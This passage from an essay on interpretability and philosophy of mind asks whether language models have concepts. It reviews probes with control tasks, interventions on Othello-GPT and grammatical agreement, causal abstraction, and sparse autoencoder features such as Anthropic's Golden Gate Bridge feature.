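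The results on misapplication are better for models than they first appear. A model that calls a causeway a bridge may have the concept BRIDGE-OR-CAUSEWAY instead of BRIDGE, but if it later rejects the label, that is some evidence that it has BRIDGE and made a mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues count GPT-4o's rejection of its own rhymes as a sign of incoherence, but it also suggests that GPT-4o has a standard for rhyming that its poem did not meet. The rejection is stronger evidence if the model isn't just agreeing with a user who pointed out the error, so it helps to ask for the second judgement in a separate conversation, as Mancoridis and colleagues did in their incoherence tests.

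For the fifth condition, Lovering and Pavlick tested grounding in networks that take images as input. They varied colour and shape separately to find out which one a label depended on. No comparable test is possible for a text-only model, because every change to its input is a change of words. If externalists are right, behaviour can't show what a model's states refer to even when it takes images, since Putnam's two thinkers would give the same answers to every question about water.

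## Reading concepts from activations and testing whether they are used

Behavioural tests don't settle whether a model has one internal state for both a rope footbridge and a motorway viaduct, so researchers have to examine its activations. They usually start by training a probe to read a property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property. To test whether the model uses this information, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

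### How a linear probe works

Suppose we want to know whether a model's activations distinguish bridges over rivers from dental bridges. We run the model on a few thousand sentences of both kinds and record the activations **h** for the word "bridge" at one layer. We then label each set of numbers with the right answer and train a classifier that sees only the numbers:

p(y | **h**) = softmax(A**h** + **b**)

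For each possible label, the probe multiplies each number in **h** by a weight from A, sums the results, and adds a constant from **b**. The total is the label's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts A and **b** but does not change the language model. We then test the probe on new sentences.

With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the labels' scores. If **h** is (2, −1, 3), the weights for that difference are (1, 2, 1) and the constant is −1, then the difference is 2 − 2 + 3 − 1 = 2, which gives "river" a probability of about 88%. Real activations have thousands of numbers per token, but the calculation is the same. Since a linear probe only computes a weighted sum plus a constant, its success means that the activations for the two kinds of bridge differ along some direction.

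### Control tasks

A good score may still reflect the probe more than the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve everything in the input, a powerful enough probe can learn any task from them. A probe for bridges could learn by itself that "viaduct" and "overpass" count as bridges, using the activations only to identify which word the model had read.

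Hewitt and Liang address this with a *control task* that has random answers. In the real task, the probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, each word has a randomly chosen label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "cat" might always be labelled an adverb. No language model could have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

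Hewitt and Liang tried several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network was a tenth of a percentage point more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but it also learned nonsense labels nearly as well. Selectivity can even change our view of where a model stores information. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may simply reflect that it makes individual words easier to identify.

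*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity was misleading. Its method, which uses prompts instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. This made it look like the least selective method, although another comparison in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't carry information about random labels, because activations that identify a word also carry information about any label that depends only on that word.

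Low selectivity is still a useful warning that the probe may have learned the property itself instead of reading it from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, also takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the property. Even if that is right, the model might never use that information.

### Comparing activations with human concepts

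Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, looked for whole concepts rather than parts of speech. They used a reverse dictionary task, in which the model reads a description and has to supply the word. "A round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" and "Earth's natural satellite" have no words in common, but someone with the concept MOON can get to "moon" from either.

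The researchers tested 67 base models and studied Llama 3 70B most closely. Each prompt contained one or more example descriptions, each paired with a word, followed by a new description. They treated the activations from which the model predicted the word for the new description as its representation of the concept. Llama produced exactly the intended word about 80% of the time with one example and about 89% with 24.

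They also tested whether the model was copying from its prompt. They paired a description with a wrong label, such as a random string, and asked about the same description. When the prompt contained nothing else, the model repeated the wrong label. As the researchers added correct examples of *other* concepts, the model increasingly gave the right word.

To compare the model with people, Xu and colleagues calculated how similar its activations were for different concepts. They did the same with two older kinds of vector, one that gives each word a fixed vector and one that gives each sense of a word its own:

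| Comparison with human data | Llama 3 70B | Word vectors | Sense vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with ratings of how similar two concepts are | 0.776 | 0.464 | 0.513 |
| Same choice of odd one out among three objects | 52.4% | 43.5% | 49.7% |
| Same category, such as animals or food | 90.6% | 77.9% | 85.1% |

Guessing would match a third of people's odd-one-out choices, and the best achievable score was about 68% because people disagree with each other. Llama did worst where people had relied on colour or texture. Its activations also predicted how people rate things on particular scales, such as the speed of different animals, with a median correlation of 0.817. The activations also helped to predict brain activity in people who were looking at pictures of the objects.

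These results are good evidence that the model brings together varied descriptions of the same thing, which is the first of the five conditions for having a concept. The pattern of similarities was also stable, with a correlation of 0.97 between the pattern Llama formed with 24 examples in its prompt and the one it formed with 120. This stability matters to inferential role theorists, who think that a concept's relations to other concepts help to make it the concept it is.

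But a system can share the structure of human concepts without having concepts itself. A spreadsheet of people's similarity ratings, for example, would match those ratings perfectly. Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023), in *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, compared language models with vectors computed from Wikidata, a database of facts. They looked for a transformation that would place each word's vector from the language model near the vector for the same item in Wikidata. For the best model, the right item was among the 50 nearest out of 4,000 for more than 60% of words, compared with 1.25% by chance. Christiansen and colleagues conclude that language models partly understand language. But such a match isn't enough to show understanding, because Wikidata matches its own structure perfectly and nobody thinks it understands anything.

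Xu and colleagues' method also makes it hard to separate concepts from words. They took activations from the point where the model was about to predict "moon", so we would expect these to carry information about the word whether or not the model has the concept. The comparison with word vectors shows that the activations contain more than a fixed vector for each word, but the extra information could still be about the word.

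Xu and colleagues acknowledge that models may not use these representations when they generate ordinary text. Models whose structure was more similar to Llama's tended to perform better on other language and reasoning tasks (a correlation of 0.831). But these models also tended to have more parameters and training data, which we would expect to improve performance anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that the structure causes the better performance.

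### The information and use conditions

Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might be able to work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but the pond wouldn't represent the word. Similarly, a probe might recover information from a model's activations that the model doesn't represent.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out what more a model would need. She takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and describes how to test them. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if:

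1. the activations carry information about the property (*information*);
2. the model uses this information to perform a task (*use*);
3. the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong (*misrepresentation*).

A probe can test the information condition. If Z is the property and **h** the activations, the information that **h** carries about Z is

I(Z; **h**) = H(Z) − H(Z | **h**)

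H(Z), the entropy of Z, measures our uncertainty about the property, and H(Z | **h**) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. If half of the sentences are about river bridges and half are about dental bridges, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's average prediction error, measured in bits, can't be lower than H(Z | **h**). So if the average error on new sentences is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the kind of bridge.

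This condition is easy to meet. A model computes its activations from the text, so the text carries at least as much information about the kind of bridge as the activations do. A page of text therefore meets the condition, even though it has no concepts. The use condition rules out the page and the pond because neither has any later processing that relies on the information.

Harding describes an intervention called *ablate* that tests for use by removing the information about one property from the activations. If the model relied on that information, it should do worse at the task. Removing exactly the right amount is difficult. If researchers leave some behind, a property that the model uses can look unused, which may have happened when Lovering and Pavlick's image networks failed their test of causality. Removing too much may harm the model's performance by destroying something else.

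In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for 12 properties, including parts of speech and types of name, at 19 points during the training of two small models. They then measured how sensitive each model's prediction error was to small changes along the directions the probes had found. As a baseline, they repeated this with probes trained on control tasks. This measure falls between testing whether a model's activations contain information and testing whether the model uses it.

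After the first few dozen training steps, the error was more sensitive to the real directions than to the control ones in about 90% of the measurements on the larger model. For several properties, however, this sensitivity peaked and then fell, while the probes continued to do well. So how easily a property can be read from a model's activations is a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depend on it.

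### Grammatical number

After "The keys to the cabinet", an English speaker expects "are" rather than "is", because the verb must agree with "keys", not the nearer noun, "cabinet". A model that gets this right may be tracking whether the subject is singular or plural. Researchers have tested this in enough ways to show how the three conditions work together, although much of the work used older kinds of network.

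For the information condition, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained probes to read grammatical number from the internal states of an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and was common before transformers. The probes also showed when and where this information became corrupted in sentences where the network later chose the wrong verb.

To test the use condition, researchers can erase the information. Millière and Buckner report an experiment by Karim Lasri and colleagues (2022) in which erasing information about number directly impaired a model's ability to make verbs agree. Reversing the information is a more specific test. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein (2026) give the example of a model that has read "I ate these" and so expects "apples" more than "apple". If researchers change its representation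 of "these" from plural to singular, "apple" should become more likely. General damage could also make the model worse at agreement, but would be unlikely to make it produce the correct form for the opposite number.

The third condition requires a case in which the model makes a mistake. Suppose it writes "The keys to the cabinet is". Its internal state may have wrongly registered the subject as singular, perhaps because of "cabinet", or the state may have been right and the error arose later. To find out, researchers can change the state to plural and have the model generate the verb again. Harding's term for this intervention is *correct*. If the model now writes "are", the fault was probably in the state, and the rest of the model was responding appropriately to wrong information.

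*Under the Hood* reports an early experiment of this kind. The researchers used information about agreement to influence the network's internal states while it processed difficult sentences, which made it more accurate.

Harding's own example is closer to a mistake about meaning. The language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. This suggestion is only a figure of speech unless we have an account of misrepresentation, which turns it into a prediction that changing the model's internal state for "waltzes" from verb to noun will make it classify the sentence as grammatical.

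Repairing an output in this way provides some evidence that a model can misapply a concept, which is the fourth of the five conditions. If a state's only function were to respond to whatever triggers it, there would be nothing to correct. But the test doesn't completely solve the problem of the frog that snaps at bees. The state could represent the number of the most prominent noun, in which case it represented "cabinet" correctly. The researcher calls it wrong because the task they chose is to agree with the subject. To show that the state itself is supposed to track the subject, we need a theory of what gives it that function, such as one based on training.

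The third condition, misrepresentation, is worth testing here because most accounts of concepts require that a thinker can misapply them. Some philosophers would drop it, and they may be right about representation in general. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that misrepresentation doesn't belong on a list of tests because representing something correctly or incorrectly doesn't by itself explain success or failure. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the condition redundant for its own purposes.

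*Representation in large language models* also criticises Harding for defining representation relative to a particular task, because this makes claims about representation less general. This is a more serious problem for anyone interested in concepts, because a state that a model uses only to choose between "is" and "are" could meet all three of Harding's conditions. Evidence that a model has the concept BRIDGE would have to show that the model uses the same state to plan routes, answer questions about engineering and understand a story about a troll under a bridge.

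### Othello-GPT

One objection to Butlin's argument was that a text predictor might learn to keep track of a game board. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in 2022 with a small transformer, Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. The researchers trained the network only on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the board or the rules. It still learned to predict legal moves with high probability, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all.

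Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations, with an error rate of only 1.7%. They explain that this was not enough to show that the network itself represented the board, because the activations might have contained only the list of moves, and a powerful enough probe could have learned the rules of Othello and computed the board from that list. This worry is more serious for the probes Li and colleagues used, which were small neural networks, than it would be for linear probes.

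The researchers therefore edited the activations to change the colour that the probe decoded for one square, and the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the edited board. This worked even for boards that can never occur in a real game. If the board had been represented only in the probe and not in the network, these edits should not have changed the network's moves in this way.

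Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that linear probes also work very well if they use different labels. Li and colleagues had asked whether each disc was black or white. The network seems to represent whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, a convenient distinction for a system that predicts both players' moves. Researchers who look only for their own categories can easily miss the ones that a network uses. Similarly, a probe for bridges might do badly on a route-finding model whose category was "ways across water".

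Later work suggests that the network's model of the board is less tidy than it first seemed. Goldstein and Levinstein describe tests by Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), which build on a theorem about formal languages. The tests use the principle that two games in the same position should allow the same continuations, however they reached it. Vafa and colleagues found that networks that do well on standard tests can differ in how coherent their underlying models are. Lin and colleagues (2024) found evidence that Othello-GPT uses a patchwork of rules of thumb, as well as its representation of the board, to predict some legal moves.

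Othello-GPT shows that a network trained on next-token prediction can develop states that carry information about something other than tokens, and can use those states. The implications for concepts like BRIDGE are less clear, because a list of moves completely determines the position on the board, whereas text gives only partial and sometimes false information about bridges. The rules of Othello are also rather like a grammar, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, because they permit some sequences and forbid others.

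### How interventions can mislead

Interventions provide much better evidence than probes, but Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that an intervention can mislead even when it appears to succeed. For example, a layer might have three units whose values for an input *x* are (*x*, 0, *x*), with an output equal to twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always 0, so the third alone determines the output.

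Suppose a researcher suspects that the network stores *x* along a direction that combines the first two units equally. She runs the network with *x* = 3 and copies the value along that direction into a run with *x* = 1. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, as if *x* had been 3. The intervention worked by switching on the second unit, which is always idle in normal operation, so she would be wrong to conclude that the network stores the information it uses along this direction. Erasing the value along the same direction would also mislead her, because the output would fall from 1 to 0. She could discover the mistake by checking whether the second unit ever varies on ordinary inputs.

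Another difficulty arises when researchers claim that a network carries out a whole algorithm. *Causal abstraction* is a way of making such a claim precise:

1. Researchers write down an algorithm with named variables. For example, it might set NUMBER to the number of the subject and write "are" if NUMBER is plural and "is" otherwise.
2. They choose a mapping that says which aspect of the network's activations corresponds to NUMBER.
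3. They run the network on "The keys to the cabinet" and on "The key to the cabinets", then copy the aspect for NUMBER from one run into the other.
4. They check whether the network now writes the verb that the algorithm would write after the same swap.

If the predictions are right for many pairs of sentences, the algorithm is a good higher-level description of the network. But Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm fits any network if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. They also found a perfect fit for language models with random weights that couldn't do the task. As with powerful probes, a complicated enough mapping can do the computing itself. Researchers can avoid this problem by allowing only simple mappings, such as linear ones, but they are then assuming that networks store information simply.

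Simple methods don't guarantee a single explanation either. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on basic logical tasks, keeping the networks small enough to search exhaustively. They found that different parts of the same network, and different algorithms, could all pass the usual tests as explanations of its behaviour.

This uncertainty doesn't always matter. If every explanation that passed the tests included one state that the model used for all kinds of bridge, we could conclude, without knowing the rest of the algorithm, that the model unifies them. We couldn't conclude this if some of the explanations instead had separate rules for footbridges and viaducts.

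Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that claims about a model's insides should reach only as far as the interventions that researchers have tried. They distinguish three kinds of question about, for example, a model's refusal to answer harmful requests:

- Do certain activations go together with refusal? A probe can answer this.
- Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? An intervention can answer this for the prompts that researchers tested.
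- Would a particular change have made the model refuse a particular request that it in fact answered? An answer for one request doesn't automatically extend to others.

This evidence does not show that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that it would work on a new kind of prompt. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a linear probe read a property accurately, but strengthening the same direction in the activations (steering) did not reliably change behaviour.

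They compare researchers to someone with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The person can't tell them apart by looking at them or weighing them, but can with a magnet. Likewise, if every text in an experiment that mentions a bridge also mentions water, researchers can't tell from the results whether a state concerns bridges or water crossings. Researchers can separate the two by adding texts about railway bridges over dry valleys. So the limits that Joshi and colleagues describe come partly from which experiments people have done, and better experiments can rule out some of the remaining explanations.

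### Representation according to five theories

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations of the world whichever of the leading naturalistic theories of representation is right. They consider five requirements that different theories impose:

| Requirement | An example of their evidence | System |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states carry information about the world | Probes can read the board from activations | Othello-GPT |
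| These states affect behaviour | Editing the board changes the predicted moves | Othello-GPT |
| They take part in familiar patterns of reasoning | Judgements about artefacts depend on the same factors as people's | GPT-4 |
| Their structure mirrors what they represent | Examples of red shades help the model to place blue ones | GPT-3 |
| They arose by a process of selection | Training shaped them | Language models in general |

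The evidence on artefacts is especially relevant to BRIDGE. Sam Musker and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-4 stories about objects such as a bundle of cloth on a stick, and asked whether each one was a mop. The stories varied what the object was made for, how it was built and how someone used it. Like people, GPT-4 was less willing to call the object a mop when any of these was wrong, and the object's structure and use mattered more than its history. Someone with the concept BRIDGE might hesitate to call a tree a bridge if it just happened to fall across a stream. But Musker and Pavlick looked only at GPT-4's answers, and they don't conclude that it reasons with a causal model of artefacts.

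Some of the evidence on colour also comes from behaviour. After Roma Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples linking words for reddish colours to the numbers computers use for them, it could choose suitable numbers for bluish ones. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues examined internal states and found that the vectors of text-only models partly reproduce the similarities people see between colours. The match is far from complete, since Xu and colleagues found the largest gaps between Llama and people on colour.

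A study of Llama 2 by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark is better evidence of structure. They trained linear probes to read the locations of cities and landmarks from the model's activations, and the predicted locations formed a recognisable map of the world. The model had never seen a map, and the probes also worked on places not used to train them. This satisfies the information condition and suggests that the model's internal states mirror real geography. The use condition would also require evidence that moving a landmark on this internal map changes the model's directions to it.

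Goldstein and Levinstein take their evidence from several systems. This isn't a problem if carrying information is enough for representation, because probes have succeeded on many models. It matters more if a theory requires a single state to meet several conditions. Othello-GPT has states that carry information and affect its behaviour, but the information is about discs on a board. Probes can find states in Llama 2 that carry information about real places, but a probe alone can't show whether those states affect the model's behaviour.

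Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence that language models represent the world is quite strong, but they don't claim to have shown that models have minds. They leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, which they think would also require stable dispositions to act.

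## Sparse autoencoder features as candidate concepts

Researchers have to decide which property to look for before they train a probe, and their first choice may not match the categories the network uses, as happened with Othello-GPT. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) breaks a model's activations down into features that nobody has to choose in advance. The most famous feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and some philosophers think it does much of what a concept does.

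### Features as directions

SAEs depend on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that a network represents each property it tracks as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with 4,000 units places every token at a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. If **d** is the direction for furriness and has a length of 1, the strength of furriness in the activations **h** is

s = **h** · **d**

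With only two units, activations of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.8, 0.6) give a strength of 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.

Some early evidence came from word vectors. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives the standard example of subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman". The result is close to the vector for "queen". The same sum works for pairs like "uncle" and "aunt", so the vector space seems to have a direction for gender.

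If a feature represents a property that comes in degrees, such as loudness, its strength may reflect how loud something is. But being a particular thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, does not come in degrees. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, interpret the strength of a feature for a particular thing as roughly how much the input suggests that the thing is relevant.

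A layer with 4,000 units can have at most 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a model can write about far more things than that. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, models represent extra features by using directions that are not quite at right angles, which causes *interference*. For example, if two directions are 84 degrees apart, a strength of 10 along one also registers as a strength of about 1 along the other.

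For any fixed amount of overlap, the number of directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, and large models have thousands of dimensions. Beckmann and Queloz repeat an estimate that 100 dimensions can easily hold 100,000 directions that are all between 88 and 92 degrees apart. That number is too high, because a theorem called the Welch bound implies that at least one pair would be nearly six degrees away from a right angle.

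Models can tolerate some interference because most features are inactive most of the time. A text about the Eiffel Tower, for example, rarely activates features for quantum physics. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) defines the interference between two features as the overlap between their directions multiplied by the average product of their strengths. Two features that are never active together therefore have zero interference, however much their directions overlap.

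If the superposition hypothesis is true, a single unit may help to represent dozens of unrelated things, so researchers trying to find a model's representation of bridges have to look for a direction in its activation space rather than for one unit.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a separate network that learns to reproduce a language model's activations. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer. For each set of activations **x**, the SAE does the following:

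1. Its *encoder* computes a strength for every feature, replacing negative results with zero: fᵢ(**x**) = max(0, **w**ᵢ · **x** + bᵢ).
2. These strengths form a *sparse code*, a very long list that consists almost entirely of zeros.
3. Its *decoder* multiplies each feature's direction **d**ᵢ by the feature's strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction: **x̂** = **c** + Σ fᵢ(**x**)**d**ᵢ.

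The SAE learns the constants bᵢ and **c** along with **w**ᵢ and **d**ᵢ. If only a bridge feature (strength 3) and a San Francisco feature (strength 2) are active, the reconstruction is **c** plus three times the bridge direction plus twice the San Francisco direction.

Training reduces the average value of the following loss:

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(**x**)‖**d**ᵢ‖

The first part measures how far the reconstruction is from the real activations. The second part penalizes the use of features, and λ sets how large the penalty is. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy the activations, since it has far more features than the layer has units. Multiplying each strength by the length of **d**ᵢ prevents the SAE from avoiding the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

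Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. Many of the features in the larger SAEs turned out to be "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens:

| Features in the SAE | Share that were dead | Features left |
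|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | About 2% | About 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | About 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | About 65% | About 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active for any one token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Because they may have left out as much as 35%, an SAE can fail to find a concept that the model has.

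### Naming the features

Training an SAE produces millions of directions, or features, that are numbered but not named. To find out what a feature responds to, Templeton and colleagues looked at the texts that activated it most strongly. For feature 31,164,353 in their largest SAE, these texts mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge.

Nobody can read the top texts for millions of features, so researchers often ask a language model to write the labels, and the labels can be wrong. Grindrod examined the features active for "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick* about growing grim about the mouth. In this SAE, trained on a very small model, only four features contributed noticeably. One responded to forms of "grow" and another to words ending in "-ing". The automatic label for a third described physical actions and states that involve effort. But the feature's strongest examples included "his knees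 flexed" and "her nostrils flared", so Grindrod thinks it responds to verbs that apply to parts of the body.

Even a correct label describes only when a feature is active. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the model's weights to work out which tokens each feature makes more likely. They counted a feature as semantic if the ten tokens it promoted most had similar spellings and similar vectors, and its influence was concentrated on a few tokens. By this standard, about 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B were semantic, although the percentages depend on the chosen thresholds.

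They then removed some of these features from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B while the models were processing text. In 88 to 100% of comparisons, removing a feature that had passed the test changed the score of the token it most promotes more than removing a similar feature that had failed. So the features that passed affect the output. But a feature that promotes "trust", "Trust" and "distrust" could represent a word and related words instead of the concept TRUST. A feature that fails could also still do something important, such as directing attention to a particular part of the text.

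### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is specific to one bridge rather than bridges in general. It is still a good test case, because Millikan thinks that concepts of individuals and concepts of kinds have the same structure, and the Golden Gate Bridge is easy to describe in many ways.

A feature is *sensitive* to the bridge if it becomes active when the bridge comes up. According to Beckmann and Queloz, this feature responded to indirect descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". Anthropic reports that discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Chinese and Greek also activated it. Pictures of the bridge activated it too, even though Templeton and colleagues had trained the SAE only on text.

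The feature must be *specific* as well as sensitive, because a feature for bridges or for famous landmarks would also respond to all of these. The researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well roughly 1,000 inputs that activated the feature matched its label. Every input that strongly activated the feature matched the label very well. Some weaker activations came from similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. The researchers had chosen this feature and three others because they were easy to interpret, so the result doesn't show that most features are this specific.

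*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on LessWrong, objects that calling this a Golden Gate Bridge feature is misleading, because most of the time when it is active the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The objection matters little if later layers ignore these weak activations, which would then be harmless noise. If later layers use them, the feature may represent something like *resembling the Golden Gate Bridge*, which is a different concept.

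The researchers also used steering to test whether the feature affects what the model writes. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally replied that it was an AI and had none. With the feature fixed at ten times its normal maximum, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour, towers and cables. It also brought up the bridge in other conversations. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version under the name Golden Gate Claude.

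Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model actively uses the feature to produce its output. Golden Gate Claude is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Steering set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, a level it never reaches by itself, and Makelov's example with three units showed that pushing a network into an unusual state can activate something that is normally inactive. Grindrod adds that steering often makes a model produce nonsense, but thinks that it suggests a causal role when it works. Claude's answers support this, since they described the bridge correctly instead of just repeating its name. Later layers can evidently process this direction as related to the bridge.

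Removing a feature at its normal strength is a better test of what the model usually does with it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B in many different contexts and measured how the scores of possible next tokens changed. They used SAEs with about 65,000 features each. Very few features pushed the scores in the same direction every time. Features connected with facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects than features involved in copying words from the prompt.

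These results count against trying to control a model by steering single features, but much less against the view that features are concepts. Someone with the concept PARIS uses it to answer "France" to one question and "the Seine" to another. A feature that always favoured the same few words would be more like a word than a concept. If a feature is a concept, its varied effects must make sense given the context, and Hoang and colleagues did not set out to test whether they do.

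### An argument that features are like concepts

Beckmann and Queloz describe three levels of understanding, and features belong to the lowest, which they call conceptual understanding. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. To predict text about the Golden Gate Bridge well, a model has to recognise that many different descriptions are about the same thing. Training therefore favours a single internal state that they all activate.
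2. SAEs find such states, and some of them are both sensitive and specific.
3. Steering shows that these states help to cause the model's output.
4. The model can apply these states correctly or incorrectly.
5. So these states are functional analogues of human concepts.

The first two steps concern the first of the five conditions, unifying varied instances, for which the evidence is very good. An English description, a Greek sentence and a photograph have almost nothing in common on the surface. If they all strongly activate one direction, the model has grouped them in a way that a list of associated words could not. This is close to what Millikan, whom Beckmann and Queloz cite, means by reidentifying a thing under varied conditions. Beckmann and Queloz also note that the model will learn a distinction only if it improves the model's predictions. The model could therefore group things differently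 from us. For example, one feature that Templeton and colleagues found responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes.

The argument doesn't establish free recombination. Several features can be active at once, so "the tall, symmetric, pyramidal peak of the Matterhorn" could activate features for tallness, symmetry and the Matterhorn together. But adding directions gives the same total in any order. If a model represented "Jerry loves Paul" only by adding its directions for Jerry, loving and Paul, it would represent "Paul loves Jerry" the same way. Similarly, active features for bridges, tunnels and ice don't show whether the bridge or the tunnel is icy. A model can keep track of these relations in other ways, for instance by storing different features at different words. Showing that it does so requires studying how the model combines features, which an SAE's list of features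 for one token doesn't reveal.

Features also have to support inference. Beckmann and Queloz describe how later layers could retrieve information connected with a feature. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature would activate a feature for being in San Francisco. They present the details as an idealised example, but cite experiments that support the general mechanism. Testing whether a particular inference works this way requires tracing a circuit.

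Beckmann and Queloz offer two arguments for misapplication. Some philosophers think a state can be correct or incorrect as long as other people can assess it, and people constantly assess what models write. Others require the state to have a function, which Coelho Mollo and Millière think training can provide. Beckmann and Queloz also say that Golden Gate Claude's false claim about itself evokes misapplication. But the researchers caused that error, and someone who sees flashes when a surgeon stimulates their brain hasn't misapplied the concept FLASH in the ordinary way. Better evidence would be a case where the feature became strongly active without intervention in a text about a different orange bridge, the model then named the wrong bridge, and turning the feature down corrected the mistake.

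Even then, the error might come from the SAE. The SAE is a separate network that computes each feature's strength from the language model's activations, and it makes errors of its own. Before calling a strange feature activation the model's mistake, researchers would have to check that it affects the model.

On the fifth condition, Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who says that any good predictor of text will contain states that correlate with things in the world, and that these states need not be *about* anything. They reply that the feature also has a causal role. That role meets the use condition if we accept the evidence from steering, but it doesn't explain why the feature refers to a structure in California rather than to talk and pictures of it. To explain that, they need the theories of function and borrowed reference already used in the debate about training. The feature gives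 those theories a particular state to apply to.

The conclusion that features are functional analogues of concepts is therefore better supported for the first condition than for the others. It also assumes that SAEs find states that really belong to the model, and several studies give reasons to doubt this.

### Random baselines and different seeds

In 2025, Heap and colleagues reported that SAEs can find interpretable features even in transformers with random weights. Such models have learned nothing, so they can't have acquired any concepts. Beckmann and Queloz cite this work to support the worry that some features reflect only statistical artefacts.

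This result is less surprising given that a transformer with random weights still gives the word "roof" the same initial vector each time, and that text itself is full of patterns. An SAE could therefore find a feature that responds to "roof" and that someone could reasonably label *references to roofs*. So we can't conclude that a model has learned a concept just because one of its features is easy to label. This objection is strongest for features that respond to a particular word. A model with random weights would be very unlikely to produce activations that point in the same direction for a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and a Greek sentence about it, because it hasn't been trained to associate them. Comparing each feature with features from a random model would help distinguish these cases, much as control tasks do for probes.

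In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. According to Hoang and colleagues, SAEs with encoders and decoders frozen at random starting values did about as well as fully trained ones at editing a model's behaviour and at probing with a few features. Frozen random directions can't be discoveries about the model, so a good score on a test where they do about as well doesn't show that a trained SAE has found the model's own features.

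This is a serious problem for anyone who cites such scores as evidence that SAEs work, but its implications for a particular feature are less clear. Among tens of thousands of random directions, a few will happen to be useful for almost any task, and a test that selects the best few will find them. Evidence that a single direction, chosen in advance, is both sensitive and specific is different, because a random direction would rarely be both. Researchers could check this by putting random directions through the same tests as the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

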